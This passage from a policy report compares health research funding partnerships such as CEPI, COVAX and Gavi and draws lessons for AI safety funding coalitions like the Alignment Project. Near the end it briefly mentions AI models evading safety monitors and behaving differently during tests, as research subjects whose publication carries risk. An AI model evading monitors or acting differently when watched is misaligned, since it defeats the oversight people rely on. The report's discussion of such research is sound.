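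The board kept the policy but promised to explain how existing contracts would secure access, as Health Policy Watch's *CEPI board reaffirms commitment to safeguard access to new vaccines* reported. It also set up a board committee to review access terms in funding agreements. By March 2020 MSF was "cautiously optimistic", although CEPI still had not changed the policy.

The disagreement was partly about bargaining. A fixed public rule makes it harder for a company to pressure CEPI's negotiators into concessions, and lets others check the result. But a company with plenty of other funding can refuse the money, leaving CEPI with no rights over its vaccine. Flexible terms make more sense for that company than for a small one with few other sources of money.

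Later contracts gave CEPI more power than MSF had feared it would have, but the terms varied widely. The consumer group Public Citizen could obtain only two of CEPI's COVID-19 vaccine contracts, both partly redacted, for its report *Covax's Choices* (2020). Each contained a *public health licence*, which lets CEPI bring in other manufacturers under specified conditions without paying royalties.

CEPI had signed its original contract with CureVac, a German company, in February 2019, two months after weakening the policy. One condition for using the licence was that the vaccine cost more to make than public agencies considered affordable. Under the narrower contract with Novavax, an American company, a high production cost was not enough on its own. CEPI could use the licence only after a regulator had authorised the vaccine, and only if Novavax refused or was unable to do further work, seriously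 broke the agreement or became insolvent.

During the pandemic, CEPI often signed contracts in two steps. The first provided a small sum quickly and set only broad expectations about access. The second provided much more money in return for stronger terms, such as a public health licence and payments that depended on progress. This saved time, but a company that found another funder after the first step never had to accept the stronger terms. Moderna, which received about $1 million, signed only a first-step agreement.

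An outside review for CEPI (2022) examined 28 agreements with 17 partners and found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. This means its terms were weakest with the established companies, which could probably make the most doses. CEPI has since acknowledged that its leverage depends on when it invests and how much, which supports its case for flexibility.

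The O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025) found some stronger terms in contracts for vaccines against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that can cause years of joint pain. These included requirements to keep replenishing a reserve of doses and to give CEPI a share of revenue from rich countries. But the review also found that one of the four contracts appeared to let the developer ask a court to stop CEPI from using its public health licence, and that only one specifically covered access for health workers. Turnover on the board's access committee had made it hard to meet regularly.

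CEPI commissioned both reviews from the same institute, so they are not a full substitute for publishing the contracts. But they identified specific weaknesses, which CEPI could fix in later agreements.

### Twelve days to the first investments

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. CEPI announced its first three vaccine projects on 23 January, when the world had only 581 confirmed cases. By November, CEPI had committed money to nine vaccines.

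| Developer | First announcement in 2020 | CEPI funding by November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inovio | 23 January | $22.5m |
| Moderna | 23 January | $1.0m |
| University of Queensland | 23 January | $4.5m |
| CureVac | 31 January | $15.3m |
| Novavax | 10 March | $388.0m |
| Oxford, later with AstraZeneca | 10 March | $384.1m |
| University of Hong Kong | 18 March | $0.6m |
| Themis and the Institut Pasteur, later with Merck | 19 March | $4.9m |
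| Clover | 27 April | $328.0m |

Three developers, Novavax, Oxford and Clover, received 96% of the money. The first awards were small enough for CEPI to make before anyone knew how serious the outbreak would become. The large ones came later and mostly paid for big trials and manufacturing. Novavax, for example, received $4.4 million in March and $384 million in May. Under today's rules, the second award would need the Investors Council's approval, so in a future pandemic the council would also have to decide quickly.

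CEPI could move fast partly because it already had partners. It had funded Oxford's work on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and Oxford used the same technology for COVID-19. CEPI also had an existing contract with CureVac, whose terms the two could adapt. CEPI had set up these partnerships before the pandemic, whereas nobody had done this in time for Ebola.

The vaccines from Oxford, Moderna and Novavax came into wide use. Queensland and CureVac abandoned their candidates, and Merck dropped the one it had acquired with Themis. Failures like these are normal in a vaccine portfolio, which is why CEPI backed so many candidates at once.

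CEPI deserves very different amounts of credit for the three successes. Its $1 million probably made little difference to Moderna, which received far more from the American government. Novavax got a much larger sum from CEPI, but then received $1.6 billion from the United States. CEPI deserves the most credit for Oxford's vaccine, because it supported the technology before the pandemic and then helped to pay for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. By one estimate that Halabi and colleagues cite, the Oxford vaccine saved 6 million lives in its first year of use, though only part of that benefit is due to CEPI, which was one of several funders.

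### COVAX and the rush to buy directly

COVAX was a joint scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries at every income level. CEPI invested in developers, Gavi negotiated purchases, WHO advised on how to divide the doses, and UNICEF handled most of the delivery. The partners aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

Under COVAX, richer countries would pay for their own doses, while donors subsidised those for 92 poorer countries. This offered the richer countries a kind of insurance, because they would have a claim on several vaccines instead of ordering a single one that might fail. Their payments would also let COVAX place large orders early, which would help the poorer countries.

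The insurance was not enough for a government that wanted to vaccinate everyone quickly. COVAX planned to cover 20% of each country's population at first, at an average cost of $10.55 a dose. A country of 50 million people would have paid about $211 million to give 10 million of them two doses each. It would have had to wait for the other 40 million people's doses or buy them elsewhere. A government could get a better place in the queue by paying a manufacturer directly, and once some did this, the rest had even more reason to follow.

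Direct purchases weakened COVAX by taking early doses it needed and leaving it with less money to place large orders. By March 2021 the United States had contracts for more than 1 billion doses, about three for every resident. Some governments also restricted vaccine exports, so a signed contract did not guarantee that COVAX would receive its doses on time.

By mid-2021 COVAX had delivered only 16% of the doses originally planned for low- and middle-income countries, according to *Global Health Governance and the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. It had shipped about 1.1 billion doses by 15 January 2022, a little over half its target for the end of 2021. The total reached 1.72 billion in September 2022, but many doses had come too late for the worst waves of infection.

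CEPI's contracts gave COVAX the right to buy vaccines first, but only a share of the output equal to CEPI's share of the funding, excluding doses that governments had paid for. Large companies such as Pfizer also preferred deals with wealthy governments, which offered better returns and fewer conditions, so CEPI had no claim on some of the most important vaccines.

Public Citizen and other critics put more of the blame on CEPI, arguing in a later letter that its weak conditions had allowed Moderna and AstraZeneca to put sales to rich countries first. The criticism is more persuasive for AstraZeneca, whose vaccine received $384.1 million, than for Moderna. Moderna would probably have turned down CEPI's $1 million if CEPI had demanded a large share of its doses in return.

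AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and CEPI had the right to audit its calculations. About two-thirds of the 2 billion doses supplied by November 2021 went to low- and lower-middle-income countries, but only about 175 million, or 9%, went through COVAX. CEPI's investment in Oxford may therefore have helped poor countries more through low prices and widespread manufacturing than through COVAX, which CEPI had helped to design.

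Public Citizen had also warned in 2020 that COVAX was merely encouraging companies to share their technology. More manufacturers would have eased the shortage that made direct purchases so harmful. But they would have needed time to learn the processes and build capacity, so they would probably have helped more in late 2021 than in the first months. To protect poor countries' early supply, CEPI would have needed firm claims on specific factories before the pandemic, and governments willing to allow the doses to be exported.

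### The plan for 2027 to 2031

CEPI's next five-year plan, CEPI 3.0, would cost $3.6 billion. Its central aim is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. In February 2026 CEPI had $1.1 billion of this and was seeking the other $2.5 billion. Ravelo (2026), in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, reports that the $1.1 billion consisted of earlier funding from Gates, Wellcome and other philanthropic backers, plus early pledges from Germany.

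On 19 May the European Union committed €73.7 million and Singapore pledged $12 million, according to CEPI (2026). Together they come to about $97 million, or 4% of what CEPI was seeking. The EU money covers both 2026 and 2027, so if it is spread evenly, only about $54 million of the total falls within the new plan. The EU's commitment also only maintains its current annual level of support.

CEPI's previous campaign, in 2022, also fell short, and several governments pledged for less than the full five years. This matters more for CEPI than for a fund that buys finished products, because a vaccine project that loses funding mid-trial may produce nothing usable.

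CEPI's *Invest in innovation* divides the programme money as follows:

- 60% for vaccines and research on the most dangerous families of viruses
- 15% for technologies that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus
- 15% for networks of laboratories, manufacturers and regulators
- 10% for work that cuts across these areas, including AI, biosecurity and fair access

CEPI wants to use AI to develop vaccines faster, but it also has to consider how the same tools could help someone make a dangerous virus. Its budget puts AI and biosecurity in the same category, which gets 10% of programme funding. Even if programmes received the full $3.6 billion, that category would come to $360 million over five years.

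CEPI has outlasted its first five-year plan, but it is not yet clearly durable, because its leaders and major funders have stayed. Richard Hatchett, its chief executive, and Jane Halton, its chair, have both been in place since at least 2019, and neither Gates nor Wellcome has left. CEPI is also still needed. When the EU and Singapore announced their support, health workers were facing another Ebola outbreak, caused by Bundibugyo virus, a different species from the one targeted by the vaccine tested in Guinea.

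## What the ten cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the ten cases count as durable, but only Avahan has clearly survived the loss of its main funder. CEPI is too young to judge. Grand Challenges and the pneumococcal AMC paid for important work, but their funders never renewed them in the same form.

The table lists Avahan and the India Alliance separately. A dash marks an arrangement that mainly pays for services, existing products or careers, and so has few new results to control.

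| Case | Who pays | Who sets priorities | Who chooses recipients | Who controls the results | If a funder leaves | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project and Sanger | NIH, Department of Energy, Wellcome, others | Each funder; later the five largest centres | Each funder | Everyone, through daily release | The MRC's missing half went unfunded for three years | Sanger yes, its equal partnership no |
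| UK Biobank | MRC, Wellcome, companies, others | The charity's board, with the founders' agreement on major decisions | The charity approves users of the data | Approved researchers, sometimes after a nine-month wait | Untested | Yes |
| Grand Challenges | Gates (93%), Wellcome, Canada | Scientific board | Expert panels, then a committee and foundation staff | Grantees, under access plans | Only 7% of the money would have remained without Gates | No |
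| MMV, DNDi and IAVI | Gates, governments, MSF | Their boards, within donors' earmarks | Their boards, on scientific advice | Depends on contracts with companies | Nobody has offered to replace Gates at MMV | Yes, though MMV still relies on Gates |
| Gavi | Governments, Gates | Board | Board, using a formula | – | A government can lose its seat; Gates keeps its own | Yes |
| Pneumococcal AMC | Five governments, Gates | Contributors, before signing | Nobody; companies qualify by meeting the specification | Companies, at a capped price | Contributors are legally bound to pay | No |
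| Global Fund | Governments, Gates | Board, where recipients have a veto | Board, on expert advice | – | Grants shrink, and American money may shrink too | Yes |
| Polio initiative | Governments, Gates, Rotary | Board of eight | WHO and UNICEF spend most of the money | – | Core partners keep their votes | Yes |
| Avahan | Gates, then India | Gates, then India's AIDS agency | Lead partners, then state agencies | – | India took over in three rounds | Yes, for its services |
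| India Alliance | India, Wellcome | Both funders | The alliance, after foreign review | – | Untested | Yes |
| CEPI | Governments, Gates, Wellcome | Board; investors can veto the largest awards | Managers, or the board for larger awards | Developers, on terms that vary by contract | The funder loses its vote | Not yet |

Funders gave up the choice of recipients more readily than any other power. They were least prepared for a funder's departure, and only Avahan had arranged for a successor to take over the costs.

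### Four explanations of durability

A measurable goal seems to have helped some of the partnerships last. The polio initiative's partners have stayed together through decades of missed deadlines partly because they can all count cases, and Gavi also fits this pattern. But UK Biobank and the India Alliance have lasted with much more open-ended aims, and the AMC ended despite having one of the most precise goals. A goal that funders can reach also gives them a natural point to stop, as the Human Genome Project did in 2003.

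UK Biobank, Gavi, DNDi and the India Alliance each have a **separate legal body**, which lets them sign contracts and keep staff when a funder changes its plans. The polio initiative has no legal identity, yet it has lasted longer than most of them. Grand Challenges put its money through a separate charity, but the joint fund still did not last.

Some of the ten cases balance contributions among their funders. The founders of UK Biobank have split its core costs almost equally, and DNDi limits each donor to 25% of its budget. Sanger is an exception, since Wellcome provides 80% of its grants, and Avahan began with a single funder. Balance helps little when several funders cut back at once, as DNDi's did in 2025.

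Only Avahan had a fully credible plan for a funder's exit. The India Alliance has a partial one, because its approval covers payments for seven years after the last new awards. Most of the other durable cases have no such plan. The polio partners have postponed planning for an exit, and MMV has not yet found a funder to replace Gates.

None of the four features is necessary for durability. Most of the durable cases had at least one large funder that stayed, so they provide little evidence about which features would protect a programme if that funder left.

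### Two partnerships that ended

The ten cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about partnerships that lasted or achieved something. Two less successful ones help correct for this.

The Health Metrics Network began in 2005 to help poor countries collect better health data. The Gates Foundation gave it $50 million over seven years, and other donors also contributed, according to UN News' *New UN-backed global partnership aims to boost access to health information* (2005). WHO hosted the network. Its board included the foundation, the US CDC and the Danish aid agency, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

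In GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Alan Lopez on November 18, 2013* (2013), Lopez, who chaired the network's board in 2011 and 2012, described what went wrong. The network first wrote standards for health data. Under new leaders, it switched to giving countries grants for computer systems, which Lopez thought did not suit them. It also gave them too little guidance, and some of the money may have stayed in the bank. The board then concentrated on the registration of births and deaths. This attracted interest in several regions but not enough money to replace the Gates grant, and the network closed in mid-2013.

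The immediate cause was therefore the end of the network's main grant. Gates's reasons for not renewing it are less clear. Lopez could only speculate that the foundation preferred technology to infrastructure and was unimpressed by the network's leadership and use of money. He also mentioned confusion about where WHO's role ended and the network's began. Being hosted by WHO probably doesn't explain the closure on its own, because WHO hosted other partnerships that carried on. WHO's *Hosted health partnerships* (2013) reports that one of them, the Stop TB Partnership, was asking for more control over its staff and budget at the time.

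Gavi also started with a large Gates grant for a fixed term, but governments became its main funders. The Health Metrics Network never found a second funder on that scale, which supports the case for balanced contributions and an exit plan.

The African Academy of Sciences lost its funders for a different reason. In 2015 it and the African Union's development agency set up a platform to manage research grants from within Africa, with support from Wellcome, Gates and the British government. The academy was Wellcome's ninth-largest recipient from 2018 to 2020, with $81 million (Breen and Kumar, 2023, *Private foundations and their global health grant-making patterns*). Its staff managed grants worth more than $250 million.

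In July 2020 the academy suspended its executive director over allegations of inflated pay, which the director strongly denied. A Deloitte audit reported that some senior managers had received pay rises of up to 38% in 2018, when the limit was 5% (Nakweya, 2022, *Major research on hold in African Academy of Sciences crisis*). A group of the academy's fellows instead blamed its governing council for undermining the platform. In January 2021 they asked the funders to protect the platform (Research Professional News, *African Academy of Sciences governance row raises concerns*).

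Wellcome, Gates and the British government withdrew their grants on 31 July 2021, citing concerns about governance. The council rejected their allegations, according to Research Professional News' *Science for Africa Foundation is already hiring*. Lawyers for some of the staff said the funders had given notice in late April, according to the same outlet's *New Africa-based home sought for programmes to minimise disruption*.

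The funders had lost confidence in the academy but not in the research. Wellcome hired the accounting firm PwC to manage its grants temporarily, then moved three programmes to a new body, the Science for Africa Foundation. Wellcome promised it more than £6.5 million in core funding over five years.

The move still delayed research. One training consortium expected money in January 2021 and had not received it by August 2022, so it could not admit 25 new PhD students. Having several funders did not protect the platform, because they all left for the same reason on the same day. A former employee told Nakweya that the platform had become "an organisation within an organisation", with far more money than the academy. Making it a separate legal body from the start might have kept it out of the academy's disputes, but would not have prevented poor management. Many of the academy's former senior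 managers now work at the new foundation.

### Does health aid crowd out domestic spending?

Nobody took over the full costs of the Health Metrics Network when its main funder left. Crowding out can weaken a programme earlier, as soon as outside money arrives.

In *The Lancet* in 2010, Chunling Lu, Christopher Murray and colleagues examined health aid to governments between 1995 and 2006. They estimated that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for every dollar of aid, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is there a flypaper effect for public health-based foreign aid?* (2010). *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) later put the figure at $0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.24 to $0.67.

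The main dispute is whether aid causes this pattern. Donors may give more to countries whose governments spend little on health, which would produce the same pattern even if aid had no effect on spending. Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out with System GMM, a method that uses earlier values of aid and other variables to isolate changes in aid that domestic spending did not cause. The method works only if those earlier values have no separate effect on current spending. A standard test checks this, but using too many earlier values can make the test too easy to pass.

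David Roodman reran the analysis with fewer of them, and the test gave bad results. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), he accepted that aid and domestic spending might move in opposite directions, but not that the study had shown why. He also doubted that governments could be offsetting all health aid with cuts to their own spending, since that would mean the American AIDS programme had put no extra patients on treatment.

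In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), Batniji and Bendavid retracted their earlier critique because of errors in their statistical model. They still found that domestic spending fell in some countries that received more aid and rose in others. They argued that where the displaced money goes matters more, since a government that spends it on clean water may improve health as much as one that keeps spending it on clinics.

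A newer study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), suggests a smaller effect. It used data on 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and counted Gates grants as aid. When health aid through governments rose by 1% relative to national income, governments' own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year. At average levels of aid and spending, that is a fall of roughly 16 cents per extra dollar of aid. If the aid continued, their model implies that the effect would build up to about 50 cents. The result is fragile, because they found no effect when aid went through charities or companies, and no effect from any aid when they measured spending per person.

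Governments probably offset some health aid by spending less of their own money on health, but the evidence does not support a single rate. These studies also concern the budgets of poorer countries, so they are weak evidence of how a research agency such as the MRC responds when a foundation starts funding its field.

### Formal and informal power

*Formal power* comes from an arrangement's rules, which allocate seats, votes and vetoes. *Informal power* comes from having something the other partners need, and the cases show four main sources of it:

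- **Staff.** Gates employees helped to make the final recommendations at Grand Challenges.
- **Data.** NHS England got UK Biobank to agree to new security checks because it controlled the family doctors' records. Sanger gained influence by producing a third of the human sequence.
- **Early money.** Gates paid for Gavi's launch, when the fund was choosing its first objectives.
- **The threat to leave.** The United States obtained a commitment on vaccine preservatives from Gavi while it was withholding money and had no vote.

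Formal power is easier to measure, but counting votes can therefore be misleading, as with Gates's single vote at Gavi.

The two kinds of power can also overlap, because some Gates employees sit on the boards of organisations that the foundation funds. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* describes the foundation's policy, which requires these employees to disclose the seat, stay out of the foundation's decision on the grant, and act in the other organisation's interests when they serve on its board. If they cannot step aside from the decision, they should document that a manager approved it. These rules limit what the employee may do, but the other board members still know that the foundation funds their organisation.

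Gates also has relationships with governments that vote on the same boards. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* traces how the foundation came to cooperate regularly with the British, French and German governments over fifteen years. From 1997 to 2024, the foundation gave more than $3.5 billion to British organisations, $627 million to French ones and $577 million to German ones. But universities were among the largest British recipients, and grant totals alone do not show that any government changed its vote.

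### Where Gates grants go

In a 2009 *Lancet* paper, David McCoy and colleagues reviewed the foundation's global health grants from 1998 to 2007. Breen and Kumar compared that paper's findings with grants from 2018 to 2020, which they took from the foundation's website and sorted by type and location of recipient. McCoy commented on a draft of their work, so the comparison is not fully independent of the earlier review.

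| | 1998–2007 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grants per year | $895m | $2.6bn |
| Share going to the 20 largest recipients | 65% | 46.5% |
| Share going to global health partnerships | 32.5% | 16.5% |
| Share going to companies | 0.9% | 12.1% |
| Average per year to WHO | $34m | $265m |
| Rich countries' share, excluding international organisations | 95% | 81.4% |

The foundation spread its money more widely, but it also gave much more in total, so its funding could still matter more to each recipient. WHO received almost eight times as much per year as before.

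Timing may partly explain the fall in the partnerships' share. Gates awarded Gavi $1.6 billion in July 2021, just after the second period ended. Adding that grant would raise the share to about 31%, close to the earlier figure.

The location figures need similar caution, because Breen and Kumar count only the first recipient of each grant. A grant to an American charity counts as American even if the charity spends it in Kenya, so the table is better evidence of who manages the money than of who benefits from it.

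### The Lusaka Agenda

In December 2023 a group of governments, funders and health organisations tried to give recipient countries more control. Future of Global Health Initiatives' *The Lusaka Agenda* (2023) followed 14 months of talks, which Wellcome supported, according to the Center for Global Development. It called for five long-term changes:

1. stronger primary health care
2. a gradual move to domestic funding
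3. joint work to reach people whom services miss
4. simpler and more consistent governance
5. better coordination of research and manufacturing

The agenda called for each fund to identify and address "power imbalances" in its decision-making. It also called for funds to support one national plan, one budget and one monitoring system in each country, and to agree in advance how governments would take over the costs. Avahan had done much of this handover planning a decade earlier.

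The agenda set some deadlines, such as asking the boards of Gavi and the Global Fund to set up joint oversight by the end of 2024. But it did not propose a new division of votes, and it left each board to carry out the changes, so the funders and governments that already had seats had to agree to any loss of their own power. The joint working group that the two funds formed in 2024 lacked a clear mandate.

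Earlier promises had a similar weakness. In Paris in 2005 and Accra in 2008, donors pledged to respect countries' ownership of aid programmes, but *Country ownership in global health* (Noor, 2022) found that the underlying imbalance of power had changed little.

Pressure for larger reforms has grown since then. In 2026 a panel convened by Accra Reset, a campaign to give countries of the Global South more say, recommended merging some global health institutions and closing others where appropriate. An international task force was preparing its first blueprint for reform that November. *Global Health Architecture* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that researchers and charities feared the blueprint would offer administrative changes while ignoring the collapse in funding and imbalances of power.

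## What carries over to AI safety funding and where the precedents fail

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. *Alignment*, a large part of the field, is the study of how to build systems that pursue the goals people meant to give them and stay under human control.

The closest counterpart to the biomedical cases is the Alignment Project, in which governments, charities and companies jointly fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science ministry, has led it since July 2025. Most of the biomedical lessons need some adjustment to apply to it, mainly because several of its funders build the kind of AI systems its grantees study.

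### The Alignment Project

The project began with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It also offered researchers up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon Web Services. More funders joined over the next seven months.

| Kind of funder | At launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
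| Government bodies | AISI, UKRI and the research agency ARIA in Britain; the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Charities and non-profit funds | Schmidt Sciences, the research institute CIFAR, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Companies and investors | Anthropic, AWS, Safe AI Fund | OpenAI, Microsoft, Sympatico Ventures |

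By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million (about 21%) from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers at 466 institutions had sent more than 800 applications, and 60 projects received grants. The total was large for the field, whose largest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, had put only about $12 million (£9 million) into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

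In February AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August UK AISI's website *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. In the meantime, several members of the AISI team that ran the project, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left to found Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. The website does not explain the change of plan, so blaming the departures would be a guess.

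### Who controls the money and the results

The Alignment Project works more like parallel funding with a shared application process, although AISI calls it a fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes, for example, four Canadian projects that joined through CIFAR's own research programme, each with C$165,000 for a year and a possible second year.

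AISI sets the priorities. It wants research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. A group of outside experts guides the research. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which received one of the 60 grants. AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small. The India Alliance's solution, foreign reviewers, would help less here because the leading alignment researchers in most countries know one another.

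AISI's staff, called research sponsors, read the first applications and helped the 101 shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). About one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, and three in five of those got a grant, so most rejections happened at the stage AISI's own staff controlled.

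OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the coalition could fund. This is plausible because OpenAI announced its grant four months after the deadline for full proposals. Anthropic, by contrast, had backed the project from the start.

Recipients own what they invent, but the project gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. Companies that apply may receive venture capital instead of a grant, and their investors may want more secrecy.

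In its answers to applicants, AISI explains what happens if a researcher changes university or cannot finish, but not what happens if a funder withdraws. The project has not had a second round, so it does not yet count as durable.

### An earlier American programme

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a similar partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) had a planned budget of $20 million over two years for systems with strong safety guarantees. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The NSF barred staff of both donors from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

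The first awards gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to the NSF. Only two were mainly about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Most of the others concerned robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems. A charity that gives its money to a public agency gains experienced reviewers and a large community of researchers, but it may end up funding the subjects that community already studies. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call.

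### Do the five lessons hold?

**A separate legal body**, such as a charity, could have held the companies' money for the Alignment Project, signed long contracts and recruited a new team when the old one left. But AISI says it has priority access to the leading AI models, and companies may be less willing to give a charity such access. A sensible compromise would be for a separate body to hold the money while AISI keeps testing models and advising grantees.

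**Limits on one donor's share** are harder to apply in AI safety because it has so few large donors. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised Resolution $160 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs, and that Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Under DNDi's 25% limit, Resolution would have had to raise $324 million elsewhere to accept even the other $108 million.

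A limit on any one donor's share would be more practical if it tightened over time. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. A dollar from another donor can then allow Good Ventures to give about one more dollar, much as in a 1:1 match. A new organisation might start with one donor and agree to bring that donor's share below half within, say, four years.

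A limit on each donor's share would also miss a problem at the Alignment Project. OpenAI's share is only 21%, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS all earn money from advanced AI, so they may share an interest in how the research turns out. A limit on their combined share would address this better and offer some protection if they all cut back in the same downturn, as DNDi's government donors did in 2025.

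**Agreed rules for releasing results** should carry over fairly well. The Alignment Project's funders could make release a condition of their grants, as with the Bermuda Principles, for example by requiring publication within three months of a result unless independent reviewers find a specific danger. At present, a grantee who discovers a flaw in a funder's model may not know in advance whether they can publish it. The project already has a strong rule for sharing methods, because its licence lets AISI pass a new safety method to every developer.

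**Time-limited company privileges** need the most change. A nine-month head start like the one at UK Biobank could cover most of a safety method's useful life, because an AI company may release several models in that time. It would also leave every other company's systems without the method. Funders could instead warn a company privately about a flaw in its own model and give it perhaps 60 days to fix the flaw before the researchers publish, as security researchers often do with ordinary software.

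**Exit plans** would have to cover people as well as money. Grantees typically have monthly calls with their research sponsor, and their work can last up to two years, so many grants were probably still running when Irving's team left. Naming a second sponsor for each grant would take little effort. The project also pays monthly in arrears, which leaves researchers exposed if a funder stops paying. The average grant is about £450,000, or £25,000 a month over 18 months, so a reserve to cover three months' notice for all 60 grants would take £4.5 million, a sixth of the total.

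### Funders that build the systems under study

Drug companies have also paid for research that affects their business. Those in the SNP Consortium, for example, paid to map human DNA, but outsiders could study it without their permission. An AI company that funds research on its own product can decide who gets to examine that product.

When the project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of direct access to training data and *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, had hampered AISI's tests of leading models. Any access companies gave was voluntary. Resolution expects them to keep some of their most advanced models from wide release for long periods and share these only with organisations that have strong security. A company could therefore limit a project more by refusing access than by voting against its grant.

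Researchers can still do a great deal without a developer's permission. Much of the Alignment Project's portfolio is mathematics or economics that needs no particular model. Anyone can also download *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. UK AISI found that two recent ones matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), although that support also comes from a developer.

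This answer works well for research on general methods. It works much less well for studying whether one company's newest model behaves differently during tests, because only that company can provide the model. NHS England's records gave it leverage over UK Biobank, but in AI safety the companies hold the models that researchers want to study. Funders should ask for access when a company joins the coalition, and write into the agreement which models grantees may study and for how long.

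### No finished sequence

Alignment research has no end point comparable to that of the Human Genome Project, which could stop when it had the sequence. Resolution hopes to gain more confidence that systems that behave well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can control, and it accepts that every one of its approaches could fail.

The lack of an end point need not prevent joint funding, since UK Biobank and the India Alliance have lasted without one. The NSF's programme used a standard that funders could apply to individual projects. It defined success as developers being able to explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable conditions, and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Funders can use this to recognise good work, but not to decide how much of it is enough. The lack of an end point is a bigger problem for pull funding, which can't work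 without a written specification.

### Secrecy and rival states

Publishing human genome data every night carried little risk, but publishing AI safety research is sometimes risky. A paper on how a model evaded a monitor would help people build better monitors, but it would also help someone train a model to evade them.

Biomedical funders have also had to restrict access to sensitive data, as at UK Biobank. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing whether a result could help someone do harm. AI safety funders could do the same, but they would have to decide who reviews the results. A company should not judge research on its own models, because it might describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. Any delay in publication should have an end date.

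Rivalry between governments is harder to manage. The Alignment Project's government backers, Britain, Canada and Australia, are close allies. They do not include the United States or China, which dominate AI development. COVAX showed that even friendly governments quickly put their own citizens first when competing for vaccines.

There is some reason for optimism, because a country that shares a safety method can still use it, unlike a vaccine dose it gives away. Each country also benefits if other countries' AI systems stay under human control. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, and a government may not want to give those to a rival. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is today's main alignment technique and also helped turn language models into popular products.

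Smaller countries might act as go-betweens for the United States and China, though it is unknown whether either would accept them in that role. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on this, including how such countries could evaluate AI systems or verify agreements as neutral parties. If the United States and China ever cooperate, parallel funding would suit them better than a pooled fund, because each could pay its own laboratories and share only the tests they had agreed on.

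### Months instead of decades

Biomedical funders could usually wait years or decades for results. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to its first awards, three months longer than planned. A two-year project that started when those awards were made will finish in 2028, after developers have replaced the models it began with.

CEPI's speed in 2020 is the best counterexample. It depended on having partners and contracts already in place, and on everyone knowing that the product would be a vaccine and how to test one. AI safety funders could also agree terms with laboratories in advance and let a manager approve small awards alone, so that work on a newly discovered kind of failure could begin within days. But they would lack CEPI's other advantage, because nobody has an equally well-established way to test whether an AI system is safe.

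Coefficient Giving, which had no partners to consult, confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation. A coalition will usually be slower on large awards, but having more than one funder's judgement is worth the delay. Slow funding also does less damage to some kinds of research. A study of one model's behaviour may be out of date before the grant ends, but a theorem or statistical method can remain useful after the model that prompted it has been replaced.

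### A specification for a safety method

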